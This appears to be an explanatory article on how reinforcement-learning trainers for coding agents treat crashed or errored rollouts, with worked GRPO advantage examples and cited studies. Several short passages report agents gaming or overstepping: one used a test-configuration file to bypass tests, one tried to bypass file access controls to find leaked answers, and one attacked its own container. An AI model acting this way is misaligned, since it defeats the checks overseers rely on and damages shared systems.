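# Whether crashed or errored agent rollouts are discarded or scored as failures

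## Rollouts, rewards and early endings

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the outcome with a number, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to turn language models into agents. An agent works in a loop in which the model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output before writing the next command. The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine where the agent can delete files or crash programs without damaging anything outside. A rollout is one attempt at a training task, from the prompt to the end of the episode.

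Sandboxes sometimes fail, and in some training runs they fail often. A container crashes, a command hangs or a server stops responding, and the rollout ends before anyone can tell whether the agent would have solved the task. The training team must then drop the attempt, mask it from the update, run it again or score it as a failure. The choice changes the signal the agent learns from. The central question is whether discarding crashed attempts also removes the pressure on the agent to avoid crashing.

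### One repair task from start to finish

Software repair is a convenient example because tests show fairly clearly whether a fix works. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trains coding agents on such tasks. In an invented task of this kind, a user has complained that a date library reads 3 April as 4 March. The task consists of that complaint (the issue), the library's code before the fix, a container image with the software the code needs, and a set of tests.

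The trainer, the program that runs the whole process, first requests a sandbox built from the image. In most of Amazon's runs the sandbox has two virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory, and it must pass a health check before the agent may use it. The prompt gives the agent the issue. The agent then searches for the date-reading code, runs it with 3 April as the input, edits a line and runs it again. Several rollouts of the same task usually run at once, and Wolfe explains in *Agentic RL* that each needs its own container because they would otherwise edit one another's files. The model runs elsewhere, on GPUs, and the sandbox waits while the model writes. In the traces that Yan and colleagues sampled, this waiting took 74 to 91% of a sandbox's lifetime, so a container has to keep running far longer than its commands take.

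The loop continues until the agent submits its work, reaches a maximum number of turns or runs out of time, according to PSRL's *SWE Agentic RL*, the documentation of an open training recipe. The trainer then extracts the agent's code changes as a patch and applies it in a fresh sandbox, where the tests run. Amazon's trainer leaves test-configuration files out of the patch because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests. PSRL's grader runs tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. The reward is 1 if the library now reads 3 April correctly and nothing else has broken, and 0 otherwise.

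The record of the rollout goes to the learner, the part of the system that updates the model's weights. PSRL keeps the command outputs in that record as context but trains only on the text the agent wrote.

### From a reward to an update

A model in training is a policy: given everything so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the weights so that the expected reward rises. In words: sample rollouts from the current policy, then make the tokens of each rollout more likely or less likely, in proportion to how good its outcome was. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) derives a version that, for a single reward at the end, becomes

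$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\,\bigl(R - B\bigr)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $o_t$ is the token at step $t$, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, $R$ is the rollout's reward and $B$ is a baseline. The sign of the advantage, $R - B$, determines whether the update makes the rollout's actions more or less likely.

The baseline matters a good deal for crashes. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, a failed rollout contributes nothing to the gradient, and the policy moves away from failure only because successes gain probability. Subtracting a positive baseline makes the failed rollout's term negative, so the update directly lowers the probability of the tokens in it. The subtraction reduces the variance of the gradient but leaves its expected value unchanged as long as $B$ does not depend on the token chosen,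 because the probabilities of all possible tokens sum to one and the baseline's contributions cancel on average. The expectation is over every rollout that the policy produces, including those that end badly.

An older method, PPO, estimates the baseline with a second network, typically about as large as the model being trained. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced an alternative that takes less compute, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of rollouts for the same task and uses their mean reward as the baseline. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, call GRPO the open-source standard and give 8 or 16 as the usual group size. But Wolfe notes that the developers of GLM-5.2 went back to PPO for long tasks.

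If two of eight attempts at the date bug pass, the mean reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Every token the agent wrote in a rollout receives the same advantage, whether the command it belonged to was useful or not. If an agent runs thirty sensible commands and then makes a wrong edit, training makes all thirty commands slightly less likely. The sensible commands recover only over many rollouts, because they also appear in the successful ones.

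Two details change the size of these numbers but not their signs. First, the group mean includes the rollout's own reward, so it is not strictly independent of the tokens in that rollout. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* shows that this only shrinks every advantage by a constant factor, 7/8 for a group of eight. Second, the original GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, about 0.43 in the example, which turns +0.75 and −0.25 into roughly +1.73 and −0.58. The same paper criticizes this division for giving extra weight to tasks that nearly all rollouts solve or nearly all fail, and its variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the divisor. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) argues that the divisor changes the training objective, while the baseline does not. The plain difference between reward and mean is enough to follow what happens to a crashed rollout.

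If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group yields no gradient. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) notes that this also holds for the version without the divisor. Such groups are common. In one run by Chen and colleagues, every rollout succeeded on 55% of the problems, and the trainer spent 74% of its time waiting for usable groups.

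### How a rollout ends early

A rollout can break off at any point in this sequence:

- The sandbox fails to start. This comes before the first command, so the agent has not yet done anything. When Chen and colleagues raised one experiment to 960 simultaneous rollouts, past the limits of their account, some sandboxes died during initialisation and others took an hour to come up. Wolfe quotes a team whose 512 parallel containers crashed the program that manages containers on a machine.
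- A tool call times out, in the middle of the loop. Yan and colleagues reproduced a case in which a shell command opened a block of text and never closed it, and the sandbox waited 300 seconds for the rest. Timed-out commands also left child processes behind, which jammed some sandboxes while their health checks went on passing.
- Memory runs out, again while the agent is working. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that creates a million files. In a test by Yan and colleagues, a command with endless output used up a 2 GiB allowance and killed the sandbox's command program in under ten seconds.
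- The container or its host machine dies. This can happen at any stage, grading included, and a lost host may take many rollouts with it. Amazon's team lost 27 whole training jobs during two rolling updates of the cluster's machines, and at least nine of them bore the marks of a lost machine.
- The rollout reaches its step limit or its context limit, the most text the model may handle at once. This comes late in the loop, and no machine need have malfunctioned. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, 3 to 8% of rollouts hit a limit of 128,000 tokens.
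- The grader crashes or times out, after the agent's last action. The patch exists by then and may be correct. A missing setting once made Amazon's grader cut off test runs at 300 seconds. With 1,800 seconds, known correct patches passed again.

Training systems also end rollouts on purpose. In another of Chen and colleagues' runs, the system started more rollouts than it needed. Once it had enough, it discarded those that were unfinished or had hit an error, which made up 60% of all the rollouts started.

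Sandbox failure rates vary widely, even within one company. Across four groups of training runs at Amazon in October 2026, Yan and colleagues estimate that sandbox failures affected about 0.3% of attempts in the first group and almost 9% in the third. Nearly all the failures in the third group occurred because the services that vet each request for a new container were unreachable. If those failures had been independent and there had been no retries, slightly more than half of all groups of eight rollouts would have contained at least one. But an outage affects many rollouts at once, so the failures are concentrated in fewer groups, and one retry cut the loss to at most about 3%.

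### Errors the agent can recover from

Many errors don't end a rollout. For example, an agent may mistype a file name, get an error message from the shell, and correct the name. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes a small open-source coding agent that runs in a loop. If a command is badly formatted or times out, the agent gets a message in the conversation and the loop continues. The loop stops when the agent submits its work or exceeds a preset limit. The same hung command can therefore end the rollout under one harness (the program that connects the model to its tools) and just add a message to the conversation under another.

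A recoverable error needs no special treatment in training, because the rollout includes both the mistake and the agent's response to it, and the final reward covers both. Wolfe gives the example of ToRL, a project that trained models to solve mathematics problems by writing code. ToRL returned the last line of each error message to the model. It also tested a penalty of −0.5 for code that would not run. The penalty did not help, and ToRL suggests that it may have made the model too cautious about writing code.

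After a terminal error, the agent has no further turn in which to respond. It can learn from the error only through the reward the trainer assigns to the rollout, if the trainer assigns one.

Some faults don't end the rollout. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a sandbox fault that could blank out command output for about 40 steps afterward. The agent kept working without seeing the output of its commands, and the final reward reflected the fault more than the agent's skill.

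### What the learner receives

When a rollout ends without a verdict, developers must decide what reward, if any, the learner receives, or the code will decide by default. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) defines the reward as the patch's score if the agent successfully submitted one, and zero otherwise. Taken literally, that rule gives a crashed container the same zero as an agent that ran out of steps. *LEGO-RL* (2026) instead reports a setup failure, not a zero reward, when a repository did not build properly. Amazon's trainer gives zero when tests fail or a patch will not apply, but retries when it recognises an infrastructure failure. Ruan, Griggs and colleagues (2025), who connected the training library SkyRL to the agent-testing framework Harbor, warn that flaky containers, slow graders, overlong contexts and rate limits each need a different response, and that mishandling them leads to stalled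 runs or noisy gradients.

This noise can seriously hurt training. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) reports on agents trained in AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps, where a reward of 1 or 0 does not distinguish a server crash from a real failure. Training levelled off at a score of about 47 before the environment was stabilised, and comparable recipes reached 73 to 74 afterwards. The repairs also included memory caps, request timeouts and better isolation between episodes, so the gap does not reflect the scoring rule alone. It still suggests that a broken environment can easily be mistaken for a weak training method. The KAT-Coder team made this mistake, and spent considerable effort tuning its algorithm before it traced a significant portion of its training failures to the environment.

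The reward also affects whether the agent learns to avoid crashes. Suppose one rollout runs out of memory and crashes while others in its group pass. If the trainer scores it zero, its advantage is negative, and the update makes all its commands less likely, including the one that created the million files. Over thousands of rollouts, commands that tend to precede crashes become less likely. If the trainer removes the rollout instead, the update doesn't directly discourage those commands. But scoring crashes as zero penalises the agent's commands just as much when a faulty host machine killed the container, because the reward doesn't record the cause.

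## Telling the agent's failures from the infrastructure's

A trainer that penalises agents only for their own crashes has to determine what caused each crash. In an agent-caused failure, the rollout ends early because of the agent's actions, such as starting an infinite loop that runs until the time limit. In an infrastructure failure, the rollout ends early for a reason the agent did not cause, such as a hardware fault that takes down the host machine. The test is whether the rollout would have survived if the agent had sent different commands to the same machine at the same time.

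Trainers can rarely check that, because they see only a symptom, usually a closed connection or an expired timer. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform that runs the sandboxes for DeepSeek's agent training. A program on each machine keeps a channel open to every sandbox and marks the sandbox as failed if the channel closes, whether the agent or the machine killed the process at the other end.

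Developers could list nearly everything that an agent limited to a search engine and a calculator might break, but an agent with a shell can run any program. As *Explore More, Drift Less* points out, such an agent can cause every kind of failure that the infrastructure can. So an out-of-memory error or an unresponsive server doesn't by itself show whether the agent or the infrastructure caused the failure.

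Sandboxes also share machines. Containers use their host's kernel (the core of the operating system), and DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 of them on a single machine. One agent's command can therefore end another agent's rollout.

A failure is easy to attribute to the infrastructure when the sandbox fails before the first command, because the agent has not yet done anything. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, had the language model GPT-5.5 read the full record and test output of 746 failed trials, and found 141 of this kind. Another 79 trials, about 13% of the failures in which the agent had started work, could not be classified confidently, even with the full record and no training run that depended on a quick answer.

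### How common infrastructure failures are

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes problems in training the model's predecessor, KAT-Coder-V2. Some runs crashed, and in many others the reward rose only slowly. The team audited a sample of early rollouts and found that about 16% contained at least one fault that came from the sandbox, including rollouts that ran to the end on bad information as well as those that ended early.

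Timeouts made 6 to 7% of all rollouts invalid, and the team traced them to full disks. Training needs many large container images at once, and at peak hours the disks were about 95% full. The machines deleted old files almost continuously, which slowed some sandboxes until they timed out. The team changed the image store to delete images early if upcoming steps were unlikely to need them. Disk use fell to about 60%, and timeouts then made fewer than 1% of rollouts invalid.

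A separate bug corrupted the grading. The training framework set environment variables that could override the system's own settings, so some graders read the wrong values and returned the wrong verdict. This affected 6 to 7% of samples before the fix and fewer than 1% afterwards. A rule about crashes would not catch this fault, because the agent still finishes, the tests run and the rollout receives a reward.

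After these and other repairs, the overall rate of faulty sandbox feedback fell from about 16% to below 2%, and training collapses became roughly a tenth as frequent. The team concluded that sandbox faults had caused many of the collapses. This is plausible, since wrong rewards push the policy in wrong directions, but the evidence is a before-and-after comparison, and the report describes no run in which only the sandbox changed.

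The same infrastructure faults occur in evaluations. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) analyses trials on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. It keeps a trial only if the agent passed, gave a wrong answer or ran out of time. It excludes the other 27% or so, which ended in sandbox crashes, setup timeouts, authentication errors or interruptions at the company serving the model. A training cluster that runs its own model would avoid some of these, so 27% is a poor estimate of the rate in training.

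Even a low fault rate can affect many rollouts if each one takes many steps. In *Belayer*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into an agent training run with a probability of 0.5%. The faults reached about 9% of rollouts and visibly changed the validation curves. That share is what we would expect if faults were independent and rollouts had about 19 actions.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, found that training tolerated more tool failures. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan trips while its tools failed at random with a message that the tool was unavailable. They then tested the model with working tools. Failure rates of up to 5% per tool call did little harm, while 10% slowed training and clearly lowered the final score. The demonstrations used to prepare the model for this training averaged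 about nine tool calls. At that length, 37% of rollouts would have at least one failed call at a 5% failure rate, and 61% would at a 10% rate.

One likely reason for the difference is what the agent sees. In Wu and colleagues' study, the agent saw a true message and could try again or use another tool. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the injected fault was an out-of-memory error that appeared as ordinary command output. The model mistook it for a memory problem in the program it was repairing and changed its next action, and the real bug stayed hidden. A false message had prompted the agent's poor choice, so from then on its behaviour could not be cleanly separated from the infrastructure's fault.

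### The AppWorld quarantine

*Explore More, Drift Less* has one of the few published rules for sorting failures by cause, which it calls fault quarantine. The paper describes training a 14-billion-parameter model in AppWorld, where the agent writes Python code that runs in worker processes on a server.

| The trainer scores the rollout 0 | The trainer drops the rollout |
|---|---|
| The agent's infinite loop, or a pathological pattern of calls to the apps, runs out the clock | The system kills a worker for lack of memory while another episode is the one using it up |
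| The episode's own code exhausts its memory allowance | A worker process crashes or stops responding |
| The agent's requests corrupt the state of its own episode only | Corrupted state spreads from one episode to another |
| | A request fails in the infrastructure |

By default, the trainer scores a crashed or errored rollout as zero. It drops the rollout only when the server software traces the fault to the server, because scoring it zero would treat the server's crash as the agent's mistake.

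The trainer removes quarantined rollouts before it computes the group's mean and standard deviation, so a group of 32 with two server crashes becomes a group of 30. If it instead scored all 32 and then gave the crashed rollouts' tokens no weight in the loss, the false zeros would still lower the mean against which the other 30 are compared.

The paper calls its attribution of faults "a serving-layer heuristic, not a proof" and describes errors in both directions. If the agent causes a fault but the server reports it as its own, the trainer drops a real failure and the group's results look better than they were. If the server causes a fault that the rule attributes to the agent, the agent gets an undeserved zero, which the paper treats as the conservative error. The paper identifies no exact method for attributing faults when the agent's code runs among the environment's own processes.

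In the table, an infinite loop counts as the agent's failure and an unresponsive worker as the server's, but a worker stuck in the agent's infinite loop is also unresponsive. The published rule includes no test for telling the two cases apart.

There is also little evidence on how much the quarantine mattered. The paper's results don't show how much of the rise in AppWorld scores after the server repairs came from fewer false zeros and how much from fewer lost episodes. The training runs did not log how many rollouts the trainer quarantined, so the number could be trivial or large. The logs show that no rollout was lost to an abort while the model was generating text, but they show this only for the model's side of the system, not for the AppWorld server.

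One way to test the effect of this rule is to train again with every quarantined rollout scored as a failure. The paper says this would put an upper bound on the effect of selectively removing rollouts, and lists it among proposed additional runs. Without that run, the paper's strong final result (86.9% of tasks on AppWorld's standard test set) is evidence that an agent can learn well when these rollouts are quarantined, but the agent might have learned just as well if they had been scored as zero.

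### A penalty for crashes in software repair

The same paper uses a different rule when it trains a 9-billion-parameter model to repair software. A patch that passes the tests earns 1 and a wrong patch earns 0. A rollout that crashes, times out, produces no patch or produces one that will not apply earns −0.2. The lower score is meant to distinguish an agent that delivered nothing testable from one that delivered a wrong answer.

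The paper describes the quarantine only for the AppWorld server, and it lists the penalties for software repair without mentioning causes. If that list is applied literally, the agent gets a larger penalty when its container crashes because the host did than when it submits a bad patch.

This penalty can have a large effect even though it is small. The groups in this experiment have 16 rollouts. Suppose 15 produce wrong patches, which score 0, and one crashes. If the crash also scored 0, all the rewards would be equal and the group would have no effect on the policy. With −0.2 for the crash, the mean is −0.0125 and the standard deviation is about 0.048. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the crashed rollout gets an advantage of about −3.87 and each wrong patch gets about +0.26. The division cancels out the size of the penalty, so −0.01 would have produced the same advantages.

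In such a group, the entire learning signal comes from the crash. The update moves the policy away from whatever the crashed agent did and slightly towards 15 wrong patches. That may be reasonable if the agent filled its own memory, because producing something testable is a step forward. If a host machine failed, the signal is noise, and the group would otherwise have produced no update.

The model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 repair tasks, still rose from 31.3% to 47.9% with this scheme. But the paper reports no repair run in which crashes scored 0, so the penalty's effect is unknown.

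### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose episodes A and B share a machine. A's code takes nearly all the memory, and the operating system kills B's worker. For B this is an infrastructure failure, since B's agent could not have prevented it, and the AppWorld rule drops B. That seems right for B taken alone, but the same policy was acting in both episodes. If A stays within its own allowance and passes its tests, the learner rewards A's commands and receives no signal about the damage they did to B.

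*Explore More, Drift Less* also introduced separate memory limits for each worker, which largely avoid the problem. With a firm limit, A runs out of memory before B does, so the episode that caused the failure is the one that fails. Isolation therefore prevents crashes and makes the remaining ones easier to attribute.

Huang and colleagues describe a harder case, in which an agent on DeepSeek's platform ran `grep`, a common text-search command, from the root directory. The search reached `/proc`, where Linux exposes internal kernel data, and reading one file there triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. By the counterfactual test, the agent caused the crash, because searching only the project's folder would have been harmless. Yet `grep` only reads files, and the agent had no reason to expect a crash. Scoring the rollout zero would teach the agent to search more narrowly, which is decent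 practice anyway, but the next kernel update may remove the bug that made the broad search dangerous.

The same command would have caused an infrastructure failure in any other sandbox that depended on the same kernel. A server that follows the AppWorld rule would probably detect only dead workers and drop every rollout involved, including the one that ran the search.

Another of DeepSeek's agents crashed a kernel by running an attack inside its own container, when its task was to exploit a vulnerability on a separate target machine. The mistake is clear from the record, and a penalty would rightly discourage it. But the symptom is the same as in the `grep` case, so a rule based on symptoms would score the innocent search and the misdirected attack the same way.

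An agent can also cause an infrastructure failure by trying to cheat. One agent looking for leaked answers tried to bypass the platform's file access controls. The attempt corrupted a filesystem and forced it to shut down. A trainer that classified this as a storage fault would discard the rollout, and the agent would not be penalized for trying to cheat.

One agent ran `yes`, a command that prints the same line forever, and the platform's recording of the output grew to tens of gigabytes. If such a recording fills a disk, the rollouts that fail may belong to agents that start much later. Full disks also caused the KAT-Coder team's timeouts, although the training system's own images had filled them.

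In other cases the agent fails because the environment gives it wrong information. *Benchmarks as Software* describes an audit of Terminal-Bench by the company Z.ai. In one task the container showed the agent more processor cores than its memory could support, so parallel builds ran out of memory. The agent's build command caused the crash, but it was a normal command that relied on bad information. Z.ai limited the visible cores and made other repairs to the environments, such as installing a package whose absence had crashed the agent. These repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Under a strict reading of the definitions, at least some of the failures behind that gap would have counted as the agent's.

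Time limits raise a similar problem, because whether an agent times out depends on its speed, the machine's speed and the limit the developers chose. *Benchmarks as Software* counts timeouts as the agent's outcomes but still runs the tests on whatever the agent left behind, and 11.8% of these trials pass. A trainer that automatically scored timeouts 0 would mark these passing trials as failures. The weakest agents in the study fail mostly by running out of time, so their scores depend heavily on the limit.

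Terminal-Bench 4.0 reset its limits on time, memory and processors. Its developers ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary and then chose limits that did not affect the scores. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, although the update also repaired some tasks and removed others. This method offers a practical way to tell the agent's failures from the infrastructure's, because if the agent would have finished with more resources, the limit was part of the cause.

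Length limits work much the same way. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward checks, cites evidence that penalizing cut-off responses adds noise to the reward. It also cites a finding that masking those responses helps when the length limit is short but not when it is long. That fits the view that a short limit cuts off many good attempts, while a long one mostly cuts off agents that are stuck.

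### What a wrong label does to the reward

Scoring an infrastructure failure as the agent's own can reverse the sign of the rollout's advantage. Suppose three of eight rollouts are on course to pass, and a host failure kills one of them. If that rollout had finished, the group's mean would have been 0.375 and the rollout's advantage +0.625. If it is scored as zero instead, the mean falls to 0.25 and its advantage becomes −0.25, so the update discourages commands that were about to succeed. The advantages of the two remaining successes also rise from +0.625 to +0.75, and those of the five real failures rise from −0.375 to −0.25.

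If such errors are truly random, much of the harm averages out. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) studies a simple version in which the checker reverses each verdict with probability $\epsilon$. If the true success rate is $\eta$, the expected reward becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] = (1-2\epsilon)\,\eta + \epsilon$$

As long as $\epsilon$ is below one half, the noise weakens the signal and makes individual updates less reliable, but a policy with a higher success rate still has a higher expected reward. In the paper's experiments on school mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model, reversing 10% of verdicts did less harm than expected from the formula alone, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the weakening.

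Host failures scored as zero differ slightly because they can turn successes into failures but never the reverse. But if every rollout has the same chance $f$ of a host failure, the expected reward is $(1-f)\,\eta$, and the best policy is again unchanged.

But $f$ usually depends on what the agent does. At Zhou and colleagues' rate of 0.5%, applied to each action, a fault hits about 5% of rollouts with 10 actions and 18% of those with 40. If a quick approach and a careful one solve a task equally often, scoring these faults as zero makes the quick one look better. The agent would learn to hurry, although it caused none of the failures. The KAT-Coder grading bug was probably not random either, because it affected only some graders, and errors that recur on the same tasks don't average out.

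The opposite mistake is to excuse a failure that the agent caused. If two of eight rollouts pass and the trainer wrongly drops one that the agent crashed, the apparent success rate rises from 2 in 8 to 2 in 7. These errors depend on what the agent does, so it would never be penalised for a command that reliably kills the server.

Service outages can produce false zeros even when nothing crashes. Huang and colleagues warn that if a package mirror (a local copy of a software library) goes down, agents may fail their tasks and corrupt the reward signal. An agent that can't install a library may still submit a bad patch on time, and its record will look like an ordinary failure.

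In much existing code, error handling determines by default how a failed rollout is labeled. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 widely used repositories for training and evaluating models. In Prime Intellect's training library, verifiers, an error inside the reward function becomes a reward of 0.0 and enters the group's mean, so it also changes the other rollouts' advantages. One of the reward managers in verl, a popular training library, turns timeouts into zeros. In open-r1, an error from the sandbox service gives every script in the batch a zero.

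None of the 50 repositories reports how many rollouts failed, crashed or were skipped next to its main score. Masters and colleagues list 51 entries for these repositories because one handles failures in two ways. In 31 entries, the code drops failures without a visible count. In 11, it includes them in the score without flagging them, and in 9 it logs them elsewhere.

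## What discarding, masking, scoring and retrying do to an update

The trainer has to do something with a crashed rollout whether or not it can tell what caused the crash. Its choice matters for both the group's mean and the loss, which is the quantity the learner minimises. An update acts only on tokens that count in the loss.

- To score a crash as a failure, the trainer keeps the rollout and gives it the reward of a wrong answer, or a lower one. The reward counts in the mean and the tokens count in the loss.
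- To mask it, the trainer counts its reward in the mean but gives its tokens no weight in the loss.
- To discard it, the trainer removes the rollout before computing the mean, so it affects neither the mean nor the loss.
- To retry it, the trainer runs the task again, from the start or from a saved state, and puts the new rollout in place of the old one.

### One group of eight

Suppose eight rollouts attempt the date-library bug. Three fix it, three submit wrong patches and two crash. A fix again earns 1 and a wrong patch earns 0, and the advantage is simply the reward minus the mean reward.

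| Treatment of the two crashes | Mean | Each success | Each wrong patch | Each crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score as 0 | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Score as −0.2 | 0.325 | +0.675 | −0.325 | −0.525 |
| Mask after scoring as 0 | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | no effect |
| Discard before scoring | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | no effect |

When the trainer scores the crashes as 0, each counts exactly like a wrong patch, and the eight advantages sum to zero.

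Scoring each crash −0.2 shifts some of the penalty from the wrong patches to the crashes. A much larger penalty, such as −2 per crash, would make wrong patches more likely after the update, because the mean would fall to −0.125 and each wrong patch would have an advantage of +0.125.

Masking the two crashed rollouts leaves the other six advantages the same as when crashes score 0, but removes the two negative advantages that balanced them. The remaining six sum to +0.75, so the update reinforces, on net, any behaviour that all six share, whether or not it helped. Over many groups, this effect averages out for behaviours unrelated to crashing, leaving a weak bias towards whatever surviving rollouts have in common.

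Discarding the two crashed rollouts gives the remaining six the same advantages as a group of six with no crashes. Half of the six succeeded, so successes get less credit than they would if the crashes were scored as failures, and wrong patches get a larger penalty. If a host machine caused both crashes, discarding them gives the fairest comparison.

Papers often use "mask" without making clear which operation the word refers to. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open recipe for training software-repair agents. Its text says that rollouts whose containers fail to start are left out of the reward computation, which would be discarding. But its equations give such a rollout a reward of 0 and a loss weight of 0 and don't remove it from the group, which is masking.

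Masking a failed rollout and discarding it can produce different updates, even though neither trains on the rollout's tokens. Song and colleagues use groups of four and compare each rollout's reward with the mean of the other three. Suppose one container fails to start, two agents succeed and one submits a wrong patch. By their equations, the wrong patch gets an advantage of −0.67, because the failed rollout still counts as a zero in the mean. If the trainer discarded the failed rollout, the advantage would be −1. When a container fails before the first command, the agent has written no tokens to mask, so masking the rollout has the same effect as scoring it as a failure. Either way, the rollout affects the update only by adding a false zero to the mean.

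The loss's denominator may or may not include the crashed rollouts. GRPO averages the loss over each rollout's tokens and then over the group, while other methods divide by the total number of tokens or by a fixed constant (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *VL Norm*). If all eight rollouts are equally long and the trainer still counts the two crashed ones in the average, the update is three quarters of the size it would be without them in the count. The AppWorld training in *Explore More, Drift Less* also leaves the tokens of discarded rollouts out of the denominator.

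### Filling the empty places

Some trainers keep the group at eight after removing crashes. One way is to pad it with copies of valid rollouts, as the developers of GLM-5 do. The mean then depends on which rollouts the trainer copies:

| The two copies | Mean | Each success | Each wrong patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successes | 0.625 | +0.375 | −0.625 |
| One of each | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Two wrong patches | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 |

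If the trainer picks the copies at random, the mean is 0.5 on average, the same as after discarding. But each copied rollout counts twice in the update, which adds noise and no information. The practical advantage of padding is that every group keeps the same size.

Retrying until eight rollouts finish without crashing adds information. If each new attempt passes half the time, the final group has three, four or five successes. The possible means are therefore the same as with padding, but every rollout counts once. Retrying also takes more compute. When a quarter of attempts crash, a group of eight needs about 10.7 attempts on average.

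On average, retrying from the start has the same effect on the mean as discarding, because the final group again contains only attempts that survived. The effect of resuming from a saved state depends on what caused the crash. If the host failed, the agent continues from roughly where it was, and the finished rollout is close to what would have happened on a healthy machine. If the agent's own command filled the memory, resuming from a point before that command lets the agent try again and removes the bad command from the record.

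### When a group loses its signal

Discarding crashes can leave a group with identical rewards. Suppose six rollouts pass with a reward of 1 and two crash. If the trainer scores the crashes as 0, the mean reward is 0.75, so each success has an advantage of +0.25 and each crash has −0.75. If the trainer discards the crashes, the group produces no update, because its rewards differed only between passes and crashes. If the trainer masks the crashes, the successes keep their +0.25, but the crashes' negative advantages don't contribute to the update.

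If the other six rollouts all submit wrong patches, the crashes give a signal only when they score below 0, as they did in the software-repair training with the −0.2 penalty.

If each of $n$ rollouts passes independently with probability $p$, *Explore More, Drift Less* gives the chance that a group contains both successes and failures as

$$P = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If 5% of rollouts solve a hard task, a group of eight has a 34% chance of containing at least one success. If two crash, the remaining six have a 26% chance. Scoring the crashes as failures would not raise that chance, because it adds no successes. Retrying them would bring it back to 34%.

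How crashes are handled matters much more for an easy task that 95% of surviving rollouts solve. If the two crashes are discarded, the chance of a mixed group is again 26%. Scoring them as failures makes the group mixed almost every time, but the crashes are usually the only failures in it.

*DAPO* (2025), a widely used training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops tasks that all rollouts solve or all fail, because those groups give no training signal. It then samples other tasks until the batch is full. If a trainer counts crashes as wrong answers when it filters and discards them afterwards, it will keep a group of six successes and two crashes, but the six remaining rollouts will all have the same score and give no signal.

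### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, changes little in the first example. If the crashes are scored as 0, the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each success gets an advantage of +1.29 and every other rollout gets −0.77. If the crashes are discarded, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages become +1 and −1. If the crashes are masked, the advantages of the surviving rollouts still have a positive sum, now about +1.55.

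*Explore More, Drift Less* shows that when advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, a group of $n$ rollouts with $k$ successes gives each success an advantage of $\sqrt{(n-k)/k}$ and each failure $-\sqrt{k/(n-k)}$. If seven rollouts pass and one crashes, scoring the crash as 0 gives it an advantage of −2.65, compared with −0.875 without the division. If the trainer discards the crash, the seven remaining scores are equal and the group has no effect on the update. The choice between scoring and discarding therefore matters most on tasks the agent has nearly mastered, where a single host failure can produce one of the strongest penalties in the batch.

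*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a comparison of common training techniques on reasoning tasks, found that dividing by the group's standard deviation can destabilise training. On easy data, rewards within a group became nearly uniform, so the standard deviation became very small and the gradients too large. On hard data, the division made little difference. Keeping the group's mean but using the standard deviation of the whole batch gave better results. This should also help with crashes, because removing two rollouts from one group barely changes a standard deviation computed from hundreds of rollouts.

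### Real endings and time limits

The question of how to treat interrupted attempts is older than language-model agents. Researchers who train simulated robots usually stop each episode after a fixed number of steps so that the robot can start again somewhere else. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues argued that many learning programs wrongly treated this stop as the end of the task.

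Their argument concerns methods that train a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given state. When a robot falls over and the task ends, no more reward will follow. When the clock runs out on a robot that is walking well, more reward would have followed. Pardo and colleagues therefore use two different training targets for the value estimate:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the environment ended the episode} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

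Here $r$ is the last reward, $\hat v(s')$ is the estimated value of the state the agent had reached, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less. Using an estimate in place of the missing future rewards is called bootstrapping.

In one test, an agent on a small grid had three steps to reach a goal worth 20 or one worth 50. When the learning program treated the time limit as a real ending, the agent always went for the nearer goal. With bootstrapping, it learned to go for the more valuable one. In another test, a simulated one-legged robot trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

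If the time limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues recommend treating a timeout as a real ending and telling the agent how much time remains. When the same hopping robot was given the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, gaining distance because the fall no longer mattered. Song and colleagues apply the same idea to software agents by having the environment report the number of remaining steps after every turn.

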